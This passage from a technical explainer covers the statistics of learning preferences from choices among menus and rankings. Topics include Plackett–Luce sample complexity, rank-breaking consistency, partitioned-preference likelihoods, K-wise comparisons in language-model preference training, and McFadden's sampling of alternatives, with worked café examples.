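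If customers name only their favourite, each choice counts as about one observation. The same 1,000 customers must then make about ten choices each, whether the menus list five dishes or fifty. Negahban and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a logarithmic factor, and conclude that there is "no essential gain in learning from large offerings". This holds even when a customer picks a combination, such as one toothpaste and one toothbrush, from many possible combinations.

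### When the favourite stands out

The results that show no gain from larger option sets concern options that are hard to tell apart. Saha and Gopalan prove their result for the worst possible weights, and Negahban and colleagues assume that utilities stay within a fixed range, so no option is chosen most of the time from a long menu. But real catalogues often contain a few good items and many poor ones.

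Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, measure how the number of answers depends on the actual weights. They scale the largest weight to 1 and write Δᵢ for the gap between the favourite's weight and that of item i. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm finds the exact favourite after

$$\frac{\Theta_{[k]}}{k} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

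answers, where $\Theta_{[k]}$ is the sum of the k largest weights.

If every other dish has weight 0.99, the ten largest weights add up to 9.91. The fraction in front of the sum is then 0.991 for menus of ten and 0.995 for pairs, so larger menus save almost nothing. If every other dish has weight 0.01, the fraction is 0.109 for menus of ten and 0.505 for pairs, so menus of ten reduce the number of answers by a factor of 4.6. The customer then picks the favourite 92% of the time from a menu of ten, so the answers are almost free of noise, and each one counts against nine dishes at once, as in the search at the start of this section.

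A questioner does not know in advance which case applies, and the best set size can change during the search because large menus help discard poor dishes, while small menus help separate the last few good ones. Yang and Feng (2024), in *Learning to Select and Rank from Choice-Based Feedback*, use this idea in an algorithm called Nested Elimination. They assume only that the options have a true order and that, on every menu, a worse option is chosen at most p times as often as a better one, for some known p below 1. They do not assume a logit model.

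The algorithm starts with all n items on the menu and counts votes. Suppose that j + 1 items remain, and let $W_1, \dots, W_{j+1}$ be their votes from highest to lowest. The last item leaves the menu as soon as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} W_i - j\,W_{j+1} \ge M, \qquad M = \frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log(2^{n-1} - 1)}{\log(1/p)}.$$

The remaining items keep their votes, and the process continues until one item is left.

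For ten dishes with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, M rounds up to 22. The rule drops the first dish when the other nine are ahead of it by 22 votes in total, or an average of about 2.4 votes each. When two dishes are left, one must lead the other by 22 votes. The rule therefore requires a much smaller lead per dish to drop one that is clearly not the best than to make the final decision.

For ten dishes with weights 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, Nested Elimination needs about 105 answers if votes arrive at their average rates. Of these, 23 use the full menu and 48 use the final pair. A knockout of pairs, in which each match lasts until one dish leads by 14 votes, gives the same guarantee but needs about 200 answers, even if the best dish is in the first match. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, Nested Elimination needs about 2,600 answers and the knockout about 3,500. Larger menus therefore save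 a smaller share of the answers when the dishes are more alike.

The hardest preferences for the algorithm are those in which each option is chosen exactly p times as often as the one ranked just above it on the menu. Yang and Feng prove that, for these preferences and small δ, no method with the same guarantee needs substantially fewer answers, whatever menus it uses. The ideal mix of menus here consists of the full catalogue, the catalogue without its worst item, and so on down to the two best items, which is why the algorithm shrinks its menus this way.

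Nested Elimination is also fast, since it only counts and sorts votes. An earlier method solves two optimisation problems after every answer. In experiments with 15 items and p = 0.9, the earlier method took 400 seconds of computing time, while Nested Elimination took 0.14 seconds and needed fewer answers.

Its main practical weakness is that someone must supply p. A cautious guess keeps the guarantee but requires more answers. In the café example, assuming p = 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 raises M from 22 to 103.

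To rank all the items, Yang and Feng split the menu into two groups once every item in one group leads every item in the other by a fixed number of votes, then treat each group separately. When δ is small, this needs less than twice the minimum number of answers in the worst case.

### Choices that depend on the menu

In the cases so far, larger menus reduced the number of answers needed, but pairs could have provided the same information. Pairs cannot reveal that a diner always takes the middle-priced wine, because a pair has no middle. Kleinberg and colleagues study rules of this kind, in which the options are ordered along one dimension and a person offered k of them always picks the one in position ℓ. The questioner knows neither the order nor ℓ, and wants to predict the choice from every possible set of k options.

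Take the diner and five wines, A to E, in order of price. The questioner does not know the prices and proceeds as follows.

1. Offer A, B and C. The diner takes B, so replace it with D. From A, C and D the diner takes C, so replace it with E. From A, D and E the diner takes D. The two wines left over, A and E, are the cheapest and the dearest, and this diner will never choose them from a menu of three.
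2. Put A on every menu as a filler. The diner now takes the cheaper of the other two wines, so each menu works as a pairwise comparison, and an ordinary sorting algorithm can order B, C and D. With E as the filler, the diner would take the dearer wine. The order would come out reversed, but the predictions would be the same.
3. Offer three of the sorted wines to see which position the diner picks.

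For n items, the first step takes n − k + 1 menus and the second takes on the order of n log n. Sorting with pairs also takes on the order of n log n questions, so the larger menus save nothing here. In the second step, k − 2 of the k places hold fillers, so a menu of ten gives no more information than one comparison. Even a better method could reduce the number of questions by a factor of only about log₂ k, because each answer has at most k outcomes.

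Finding only the position takes far fewer answers. The questioner takes any k + 1 items and offers every menu that leaves one of them out. Only two items win, and the smaller of their win counts gives the position, counted from one end or the other. With four wines offered three at a time, a diner who always takes the middle-priced wine chooses two of the wines twice each, and a diner who always takes the cheapest chooses one wine three times and another once.

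The method also extends to a population in which some people pick the cheapest option, some the middle one and some the most expensive, as long as everyone puts the options in the same order. If every position has people who pick it and no two positions are equally popular, on the order of n log n answers are still enough, with high probability.

The algorithm needs far more answers if the questioner cannot choose the menus and has to work with random ones, as in many sales records. It learns from menus that contain k − 2 fillers, and random menus rarely do. For positions other than the two ends, Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound of order $n^{k-1} \log n \log\log n$ answers to predict almost all choices. Each additional place on the menu multiplies the bound by n. The bound is still a small share of all possible menus, but for 1,000 wines and menus of five it is trillions of answers.

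These guarantees do not cover people who avoid an option because it resembles another on the menu, since such choices depend on how far apart the options are as well as on their order.

### The respondent's effort and errors

All of these results are about the number of answers, but choosing from ten dishes takes more effort than choosing from two, and how much more depends on how people choose.

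Suppose a customer reads about each dish once and forms an impression of it. A menu of ten then takes five times as much reading as a pair. If the dishes are almost equally good, naming the favourite of ten provides only 1.8 times as much information as choosing from a pair, so the customer provides less information per dish read. Naming the top three provides 5.3 times as much, roughly in proportion to the reading, and a complete ranking provides 14 times as much with no extra reading.

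If the customer compares dishes two at a time in their head, finding the favourite of ten takes nine comparisons, and sorting all ten can take 22 or more. These answers are worth only 1.8 and 14 pairwise comparisons, so the questioner might as well ask for the pairs directly. The calculation changes when one dish clearly stands out. It also changes when the customer was going to read the menu and order anyway, because the answer then takes no extra effort, even if it reveals little.

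Long menus may also make people less accurate. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the random part of utility has the same spread on every menu and at every place in a ranking, but the spread grows if a longer menu makes people skim. When the spread is s times as large, each answer carries about 1/s² as much information about near-equal dishes. A best-of-ten choice therefore becomes less informative than a single pairwise comparison once the spread is more than 1.34 times as large. The threshold is 2.3 times for a top-three ranking and 3.8 times for a complete ranking.

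How quickly s grows with the length of a menu depends on how people choose, so it can't be derived from the theorems. A questioner can estimate s by giving the same customers both pairs and long menus. Noisier answers make a logit model fit utilities that are closer together, so if the differences in utility estimated from the menus are half as large as those estimated from the pairs, s is about 2. This only works if the menu does not change the preferences themselves. If a diner chooses a wine because it is the middle-priced one on the list, the menu is affecting the choice systematically, and fitting a logit model to more of that diner's orders would not correct the error.

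## Turning set choices into pairs: what is saved and what is lost

A questioner can fit a model directly to menu choices or rankings, or can first split each answer into pairwise comparisons. If a customer orders curry from a menu of curry, soup and salad, the split produces two comparisons, curry over soup and curry over salad. Statisticians call this rank-breaking, and they treat the resulting comparisons as independent. They can then apply any method for pairs, such as Rank Centrality. The split can save a great deal of computation or none, depending on the form of the answers, and it can bias the estimated weights.

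### When the exact likelihood is easy

Splitting an ordinary menu choice into pairs saves almost no computation. The log-likelihood of the multinomial logit model is concave for menu choices, as it is for pairs, and computing it for each choice takes one pass over the menu.

A complete ranking is nearly as easy, because the Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices. Ragain and Ugander (2019) call this construction repeated selection in *Choosing to Rank*. For ten dishes, the log-likelihood is a sum of nine terms, one for each choice. A computer can find all nine normalising sums in a single pass, starting at the bottom of the ranking and adding one weight at a time. Splitting the same ranking into pairs adds work, because it produces 45 comparisons. Ragain and Ugander prove that repeated selection gives probabilities that add up to 1 over all rankings for any choice model, including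 those without IIA, so anyone who can fit such a model to choices can also fit it to rankings.

Answers that leave part of the order open are harder to handle. Suppose the café asks customers to tick the two dishes they like most, and someone ticks curry and soup. Both dishes rank above salad, but their order is unknown, so two rankings fit this answer. With weights 3, 2 and 1 for curry, soup and salad, the ranking with curry first has probability 1/3 and the ranking with soup first has probability 1/4, so the answer has probability 7/12.

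In general, the exact likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking consistent with the answer. If a customer ticks 20 of the 30 dishes on a menu, the sum has about 2.4 billion billion terms, one for each order of the ticked dishes. The order of the unticked dishes adds no terms, because the probabilities of their possible orders add up to 1. A naive program would compute such a sum for every customer each time it adjusted the weights.

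### Which splits give the right odds

Splitting the ticks into pairs avoids the sum. A customer who ticks curry and soup but not salad contributes two comparisons, curry over salad and soup over salad. But the weights estimated from these comparisons are wrong.

Ticking two of three dishes is equivalent to naming the worst one. In the example, curry comes last with probability 3/20, soup with probability 4/15 and salad with probability 7/12. The split therefore produces "curry over salad" 7/12 of the time and "salad over curry" 3/20 of the time, a ratio of about 3.9 to 1, when the true odds are 3 to 1. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to 3.9. The other two pairs have ratios of about 1.8 and 2.2, which multiply to 3.9. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the comparisons perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the comparisons alone.

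The error arises because the split keeps some comparisons more often than others. When curry ranks above salad, the split records this only if soup also ranks above salad, which happens 7/9 of the time. When salad ranks above curry, the split records this only if soup also ranks above curry, which happens 3/5 of the time. The split therefore overrepresents salad's losses to curry.

Splitting a menu choice does not have this problem. Customers order curry with probability 1/2 and salad with probability 1/6, so the ratio is exactly 3 to 1. This split also discards the comparison between curry and salad when the customer orders soup. But it keeps two thirds of curry's wins over salad and two thirds of salad's wins over curry, so the odds stay the same.

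The table shows the result of five ways to split a complete ranking of the three dishes.

| Comparisons kept from each ranking | Ratio of "curry over salad" to "salad over curry" |
|---|---|
| First over second, first over third | 3.0 |
| All three pairs | 3.0 |
| First over third, second over third | 3.9 |
| First over second, second over third | 2.3 |
| First over third only | 5.0 |

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) identified general classes of consistent and inconsistent splits under the Plackett–Luce model. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives an exact condition for consistency. For each position in the ranking, the split must either include the comparisons between the item there and every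 item below it, all with the same weight, or include none of them. Different positions may have different weights.

Each position in a ranking can be split into pairs for the same reason a menu choice can, because the item in that position wins a new choice among the items left after those above it are removed. A top-m ranking can therefore be split safely if each of the m named items is compared with every item below it. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking, or only the best item with the worst, violates the condition.

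### What a consistent split still loses

Even a consistent split ignores the dependence between comparisons from the same ranking. If a customer ranks curry above soup and soup above salad, curry must also be above salad. Treating the three comparisons as independent gives positive probability to cycles, which no ranking can produce. With the café's weights, the six possible rankings receive a total probability of 0.8, and the other 0.2 goes to the two cycles. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) notes that when a ranking is split into all its pairs, each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the dependence between comparisons is lost.

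The effect on accuracy is modest when the options are almost equally good. A best-of-k choice then loses no information at all from splitting. For a complete ranking, one can compare the variance of the estimates with and without the split. The fraction of the information that survives is

$$\frac{3k(k-1)}{4(k+1)(k - H_k)}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}.$$

Splitting a complete ranking into pairs keeps 94% of its information when it has four options and 87% when it has ten. The share falls towards 75% for very long rankings. A complete ranking of ten dishes is worth about 14.1 pairwise comparisons under the exact likelihood and about 12.3 after the split.

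Splitting answers into pairs has a larger effect on how accurate the estimates appear. If software treats the 45 comparisons from each ranking as independent, it will report standard errors about half as large as they should be, because the comparisons contain only as much information as 12.3 independent ones. A best-of-ten choice produces nine comparisons with as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so the reported standard errors are too small by a factor of 2.2. Analysts can avoid this by resampling whole answers instead of single pairs when they measure how much the estimates vary.

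### Generalised rank-breaking

Some answers leave so much of the order open that no consistent split into pairs exists. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, give an example with six items. With dishes in place of their numbered items, a customer prefers

- curry and soup to lasagne and salad,
- lasagne to pizza, and
- salad and pizza to bread.

These preferences imply 12 pairwise comparisons and are compatible with six complete rankings. Using all 12 biases the estimates, and the condition for consistent estimates rules out using any of them.

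Khetan and Oh propose splitting such answers into pieces larger than pairs. Their method first sorts the dishes into an ordered partition, a sequence of groups in which every dish in one group ranks above every dish in the next. It makes as many groups as the answer allows, which here is three: curry and soup; then lasagne, salad and pizza; then bread. The partition loses the customer's preference for lasagne over pizza, because salad could rank above, below or between them.

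Each group except the last then yields the statement that all its members rank above everything in the later groups. In the example, curry and soup rank above the other four dishes, and lasagne, salad and pizza rank above bread. To find the probability of such a statement, the computer adds one term for each possible order of the upper group, which means two terms for curry and soup and six for lasagne, salad and pizza.

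The questioner controls the amount of computation by choosing a number M and discarding every statement whose upper group has more than M members. With M = 1 the answer above contributes nothing, with M = 2 it contributes the statement about curry and soup, and with M = 3 it contributes both. The questioner treats the remaining statements as independent, and the resulting log-likelihood is still concave. Khetan and Oh prove that the estimates are consistent when everyone ranks the whole catalogue into groups of the same fixed sizes, as long as M is large enough to keep at least one statement.

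They illustrate the trade-off with customers who name their favourite dish, then their next two without ordering them, then their next three, and so on. The computation needed for one step of the fitting algorithm grows in proportion to M! × dn, where M is the size of the largest group the method keeps, d is the number of dishes and n is the number of customers. Their error bound depends on the total number of dishes in the upper groups kept, which is M(M + 1)/2 per customer. The table combines the computation and the error bound, counting every term in the sums and ignoring constants that do not depend on M.

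| M | Terms to add per customer, relative to M = 1 | Customers needed for the same accuracy | Total work for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 153 | 1/15 | 10.2 |

Moving from M = 1 to M = 2 reduces the number of customers needed by two thirds without increasing the total work. At M = 5, the questioner needs a fifteenth of the customers but must do about ten times the work.

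Khetan and Oh measured this trade-off in a simulation with 256 items. Each simulated person saw 32 of them and sorted their favourites into groups of one to five. With more people, a smaller M reached the same accuracy in less computing time. The estimate based on all implied pairs had an error that stopped falling as the data grew. But in small samples this estimate could be better, because it used more of each answer and its bias mattered less than the noise.

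Their other tests suggest that the order within a small group of favourites adds very little information. When simulated people picked a few favourites from 32 items without ordering them, the method was as accurate as an estimator that was given the order. The information calculation for near-equal options gives a similar result. Ticking three favourites out of ten gives as much information as 5.27 pairwise comparisons, and listing the same three in order gives as much as 5.33. A café can therefore ask customers to tick their favourites without ordering them, as long as it does not then split the ticks into pairs.

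Khetan and Oh also used real rankings by 5,000 people, who each ordered ten types of sushi from a catalogue of 100. They hid the order within each person's top m and within the rest. For m up to six, their method matched the estimator given the order of the top group. They used a Plackett–Luce fit to the complete data as the true weights, so the test measures how well the method recovers that fit, but not how well the fit describes people's taste in sushi.

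### An integral in place of the factorial sum

*Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to compute the probability of an unordered group without listing its orders. It uses another description of the Plackett–Luce model, in which each dish arrives at a random time and the order of arrival is the ranking. If the arrival time of a dish with weight w is exponentially distributed with rate w, the rankings have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

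A customer ticks the group A and leaves the group B unticked if every dish in A arrives before the first dish in B. Let $W_B$ be the total weight of B. If the first dish in B arrives at time T, then $u = e^{-W_B T}$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given u, each dish i in A has arrived by then with probability $1 - u^{w_i/W_B}$, independently of the others. Averaging over u gives

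$$P(A \text{ above } B) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in A} \left(1 - u^{w_i / W_B}\right) du.$$

For curry and soup above salad, this is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - u^3)(1 - u^2)\, du = 1 - \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{7}{12},$$

the same value as the sum over rankings.

With larger groups, a computer evaluates the product at many values of u and averages the results. An answer with several ordered groups needs one such integral for each group except the last. For a fixed numerical accuracy, the computation needed for the likelihood and its gradient grows with the cube of the size of the largest of these groups instead of its factorial. For 20 ticked dishes, the cube is 8,000, while the factorial, which is the number of possible orders, is about 2.4 billion billion.

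Ma and colleagues tested how much accuracy this recovers by training neural networks to tag documents. Each document's correct labels correspond to the ticked dishes. In a collection with 31,000 possible labels and about 19 correct ones per document, 63% of the network's top five suggestions were correct, compared with 57% for a network trained on pairs with RankNet, a standard method. In another collection, with about five correct labels per document, the pairwise method did slightly better, at 52.6% against 51.8%. Ma and colleagues explain that splitting loses little information when the group of correct labels is small.

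Using pairs also did not always save time or memory. In simulations, the pairwise methods' time and memory use grew faster with the number of items, and RankNet ran out of memory at 100,000 items.

The integral can also be used in Khetan and Oh's method, where it removes the factorial growth in computing time that required M to be small. It does not recover preferences within a group, such as lasagne over pizza. The exact likelihood of an arbitrary partial order is still hard to compute.

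### Rankings in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice between whole rankings and pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rank several responses to a prompt. The developers fit a reward model to these judgments, which assigns each response a utility, and train the language model to produce responses with high utility. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI collected rankings of K responses and split each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

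In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared this split with fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the responses are varied enough, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with either method, where n is the number of rankings. Ordinary pairwise answers give the same rate.

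Zhu and colleagues show that the direct method has the smaller variance for large n. Their bound for this method contains an extra factor of K², which taken literally would favour pairs, but they think the factor probably comes from a loose proof. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the direct method was more accurate for K = 4, and its advantage was larger for K = 9. In the calculation for near-equal options, splitting also loses more as K grows, from about 6% of the information for four responses to about 12% for nine.

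These results concern how well each method estimates the reward. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested whether whole rankings also lead to better language models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO defines the utility of a response y to a prompt x as

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

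where π is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. It then maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the preferred responses. Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, keeps this utility but uses the likelihood of a best-of-k choice or a top-m ranking.

The experiments used two choice models, the multinomial logit (with its extension to rankings) and Mallows-RMJ. In Mallows-RMJ, only the order of the options matters, and people choose each option a fixed fraction as often as the one ranked just above it in the set. For each of about 64,000 prompts, the original model wrote five responses, and a separate reward model, rather than people, ranked them.

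The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts. Each score is the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled score corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer responses.

| Training data and choice model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, judge GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, judge GPT-5-mini | Training hours |
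|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst response, Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| All pairs implied by the top two (DPO) | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | – | 11.5 |
| Best of five, logit | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Top two of five, logit | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
| Best and worst response, Mallows-RMJ | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 1.5 |
| Top two of five, Mallows-RMJ | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 3.5 |

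Before correction for length, training on the best of five scores about eight points higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. But replacing the Bradley–Terry model with Mallows-RMJ gives a similar gain using only the best and worst responses, so much of the improvement does not require larger sets. Most of the gain also disappears after correction for length, which suggests that the new methods scored higher partly because their responses were longer. On Arena-Hard, the ranked-choice methods score three to five points higher than DPO when GPT-4.1-mini is the judge. When GPT-5-mini is the judge, both logit versions score slightly below DPO, and the best version for top-two rankings scores about the same.

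The results for other models are also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, top-two training with Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by one point on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error, but had a lower length-controlled score on AlpacaEval. On Mistral-7B, it had the best AlpacaEval scores, while SimPO, a pairwise method, did better on Arena-Hard.

The clearest difference in the table is that training on all implied pairs took more than seven times as long as ordinary DPO and scored lower. The consistency theorems would not predict this. Under the Plackett–Luce model, splitting a top-two ranking into all its pairs is consistent, while comparing only the best and worst responses turned odds of 3 to 1 into 5 to 1 in the café example. But the theorems assume that rankings vary randomly as the Plackett–Luce model describes, and these rankings did not, because a reward model gave each response a fixed score. The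 theorems are also about recovering utilities, while the tests measured how often a judge preferred the final model's responses. The lower score may be due to overfitting, since the seven pairs from each prompt repeat the same few responses.

Longer rankings did not help either. With Mallows-RMJ and five responses, the plain AlpacaEval score was 53.0 for the top two, 52.6 for the top three and 51.1 for the top four, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise. If so, paying people to rank all five responses would be a poor use of their time, but testing this would require an experiment with human rankings.

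## Computing the probability of a choice from a very large set

In the multinomial logit model, the log-likelihood of a choice of i from the option set S is

$$v_i - \log \sum_{j \in S} e^{v_j}.$$

The derivative of log P(i | S) is 1 − P(i | S) with respect to the utility of the chosen option i, and −P(j | S) with respect to the utility of any other option j. When a customer orders curry from a menu of ten dishes, fitting the model to that choice therefore raises the utility of curry and lowers the utility of each other dish in proportion to that dish's probability of being ordered. An answer to "curry or soup?" changes only the utilities of curry and soup.

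Describing the dishes by a few features does not remove the sum. If $x_j$ is the list of features of dish j and utility is β · $x_j$, the gradient with respect to the feature weights β is

$$x_i - \sum_{j \in S} P(j \mid S)\, x_j,$$

the features of the chosen dish minus the average features that the model predicts. There may be only five weights to estimate, but the average still covers the whole option set.

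The amount of computation depends on how often the sum changes. If all customers of a shop see the same million products at the same prices, and the model assigns each product the same utility for every customer, one sum of a million terms is enough for all purchases. If prices or customers differ from one purchase to the next, 100,000 purchases need 100,000 sums, or 100 billion terms, each time the computer adjusts the weights. With a few hundred options, even computing a separate sum for each purchase is manageable. Keane and Wasi (2012), in *Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Many Alternatives Using Random Subsets*, note that modern computers can fit the plain logit model to very large option sets and datasets. They are concerned with richer models, where each probability takes far more computation than one sum.

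### Choice probabilities without a formula

In the probit model, the random parts of utility are normally distributed and may be correlated. A pair is still easy, because the difference between two normally distributed quantities is itself normal. The probability of choosing curry (i) over soup (j) is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random parts. A computer evaluates this almost instantly.

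A person chooses curry from a menu of ten if its utility exceeds that of each of the other nine dishes. The nine differences between curry's utility and the others' are correlated, if only because they all include the random part of curry's utility, so we cannot multiply their separate probabilities. The probability of choosing curry is the integral of a nine-dimensional normal density over the region where curry's utility is the highest. With k options, the integral has k − 1 dimensions. A grid with 20 points in each dimension has 20 points for a pair and 512 billion for a menu of ten.

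There is a shortcut if the random parts are independent. Once the random part of curry's utility is fixed at some value x, the other dishes lose to it independently of each other. With random parts of unit variance, this gives

$$P(i \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x) \prod_{j \ne i} \Phi(v_i - v_j + x)\, dx,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. This is a one-dimensional integral, however long the menu. But the usual reason for choosing a probit model is to allow for correlation, as between the red bus and the blue bus, and then the shortcut no longer applies.

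Analysts therefore estimate the probability by simulation. The computer draws random parts for all the options many times and counts how often curry ranks highest. The number of dimensions does not directly affect the accuracy, but probabilities tend to be small when there are many options, and small probabilities need many draws. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 draws by simple counting. More refined simulators need fewer draws, but the computer must still repeat the simulation for every observed choice and every change to the parameters.

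If the goal is only to find the best items, it may be possible to avoid computing choice probabilities. Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, counts how often people choose each item and returns those chosen most often. When menus are random and of equal size, and the random parts are independent with the same distribution, an item with a higher utility has a higher expected count. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether the noise is Gumbel or normal. Nguyen proves that the number of answers needed grows like n log n, the best possible order, and found the method several orders of magnitude faster than standard ones. However, the counts do not give utilities, and as with pairs, they favour items that mostly faced weak competitors.

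### McFadden's sampling of alternatives

In 1978, McFadden showed how to estimate the weights of a logit model without computing the full normalising sum. For each observed choice, the analyst follows four steps.

1. Keep the chosen option.
2. Draw some of the other options at random. Together with the chosen one, they form the sample D.
3. For every option j in D, compute π(D | j), the probability that this procedure would have produced the same sample if the person had chosen j.
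4. Fit the model as if the person had chosen from D, after adding log π(D | j) to the utility of each option.

The probability used in the last step is

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{v_i + \log \pi(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{v_j + \log \pi(D \mid j)}}.$$

If every unchosen option is equally likely to enter the sample, π(D | j) is the same for all options in D and cancels. The analyst can then fit an ordinary logit model to the samples.

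The correction matters when some options are more likely than others to enter the sample. In the café with weights 3, 2 and 1 for curry, soup and salad, suppose the analyst adds one other dish to each order, drawn in proportion to its popularity. The analyst adds salad to a curry order with probability 1/3 and curry to a salad order with probability 3/5. Of all orders, 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 are therefore curry orders with salad added, and 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10 are salad orders with curry added. Without a correction, the odds of curry against salad would appear to be 5 to 3 instead of 3 to 1. The formula multiplies curry's true weight of 3 by 1/3 and salad's true weight of 1 by 3/5, which gives 1 and 0.6 and matches the observed odds of 5 to 3.

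In *Sampling of Alternatives in MEV Models*, Paschalidis, Vortisch and colleagues (2025) derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. The probability that the person chooses i and the analyst then draws D is P(i | S) π(D | i). Dividing this by the sum of the same expression over all options in D gives the probability that i was the choice, given D. Every P(j | S) has the full normalising sum as its denominator, so the sum cancels and the formula gives the exact probability of the choice given the sample. This is why the estimates converge to the true weights as the number of choices grows, even if each sample has only a few options.

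The method requires that any option in D could have been the chosen one. If the analyst always added to the chosen dish the next more expensive dish on the menu, the cheaper dish in each sample would always be the chosen one. The formula would give it a probability of 1 whatever the weights, and the answers would contain no usable information.

### What sampling costs in precision

When options are almost equally good, a best-of-k choice contains information proportional to 1 − 1/k. A random sample of ten options from a thousand therefore keeps 0.9/0.999, or about 90%, of the information in the original choice. Real options usually differ more in quality, so this figure may not apply to them.

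Domanski and von Haefen (2010), in *Estimation and Welfare Analysis from Mixed Logit Recreation Demand Models*, measured the loss with data on 513 people who fished at 569 lake sites in Wisconsin. They fitted a logit model to all the sites and to random samples, then used it to estimate how much anglers would pay for various improvements. Sampling half of the sites saved 56% of the computing time and made the confidence intervals 6% wider. Sampling an eighth, or 71 sites, saved 90% of the time and made the intervals 33% wider. Using all the sites, they estimated that anglers would pay $0.70 per trip for new boat ramps, with a 95% interval from $0.63 to $0.76. Using an eighth of the sites, the estimate averaged $0.65, with an interval from $0.56 to $0.73.

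If the options were nearly equal, a sample of 71 from 569 would keep almost 99% of the information, but intervals that are a third wider mean that only about 57% was kept. This is probably because few anglers would drive across the state for an ordinary lake, so most randomly drawn lakes are not serious alternatives to the chosen one and add little information. Sampling less than an eighth of the sites saved too little time to justify the lost precision. Going from 5% of the sites to 1% saved about 1% more time but more than tripled the loss of precision.

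Sampling also makes it harder to compare models. With fewer alternatives, each chosen option gets a higher probability, so log-likelihoods from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Keane and Wasi found that even when both models used samples of the same size, smaller samples reduced the advantage of the true model over a simpler, wrong one, so a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters would too often favour the simpler model. Domanski and von Haefen deal with this by recomputing the log-likelihood on the full option set after fitting.

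### Why the proof fails when tastes vary

In a mixed logit model, the feature weights β vary from person to person according to some distribution. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks an option is the average of the individual logit probabilities over that distribution. Each individual probability has its own normalising sum, so the derivation from Bayes' theorem no longer has a common denominator to cancel.

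Suppose a menu lists 100 dishes, half of the customers always order curry, and the other half pick a dish at random. For each order, the analyst forms a sample of ten dishes: the one ordered and nine others drawn at random. Curry is in every curry lover's sample but in only a tenth of the random choosers' samples, so curry lovers account for 10 out of 11 samples that contain curry. Curry was the dish ordered in 92% of these samples. A model that correctly assumes half of the customers are curry lovers, but treats each sample as the full menu, predicts only 55%.

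An analyst who knows the two types and estimates only their shares from the data would conclude that 91% of customers are curry lovers. More orders would not correct this error, but larger samples of dishes would reduce it. With samples of 50 dishes, the estimate falls to 67%, and it reaches the true 50% only with the full menu.

Guevara and Ben-Akiva showed in 2013 how to correct the formula. As Dekker, Bansal and Huo (2025), in *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives in multinomial logit*, describe it, each person's logit probability is multiplied by

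$$W = \frac{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\, P(j \mid S, \beta)}{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\, P(j \mid S)}$$

before averaging. W measures how much more likely this sample is for someone with weights β than for a random member of the population. For samples that contain curry, it is 1.82 for curry lovers and 0.18 for random choosers, which restores the correct prediction of 92%.

Computing W requires the probabilities on the full option set, which sampling was supposed to avoid. Guevara and Ben-Akiva tested approximations in simulations where 1,000 people each chose once from 1,000 options and the analyst kept only five. The taste for the single feature had mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.8. Ignoring W by setting it to 1 underestimated the mean by 0.04 and the standard deviation by 0.12. Approximating W from the options' overall popularity gave errors of 0.09 and 0.08, respectively, and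 Guevara and Ben-Akiva recommended ignoring W.

### How large the error is in practice

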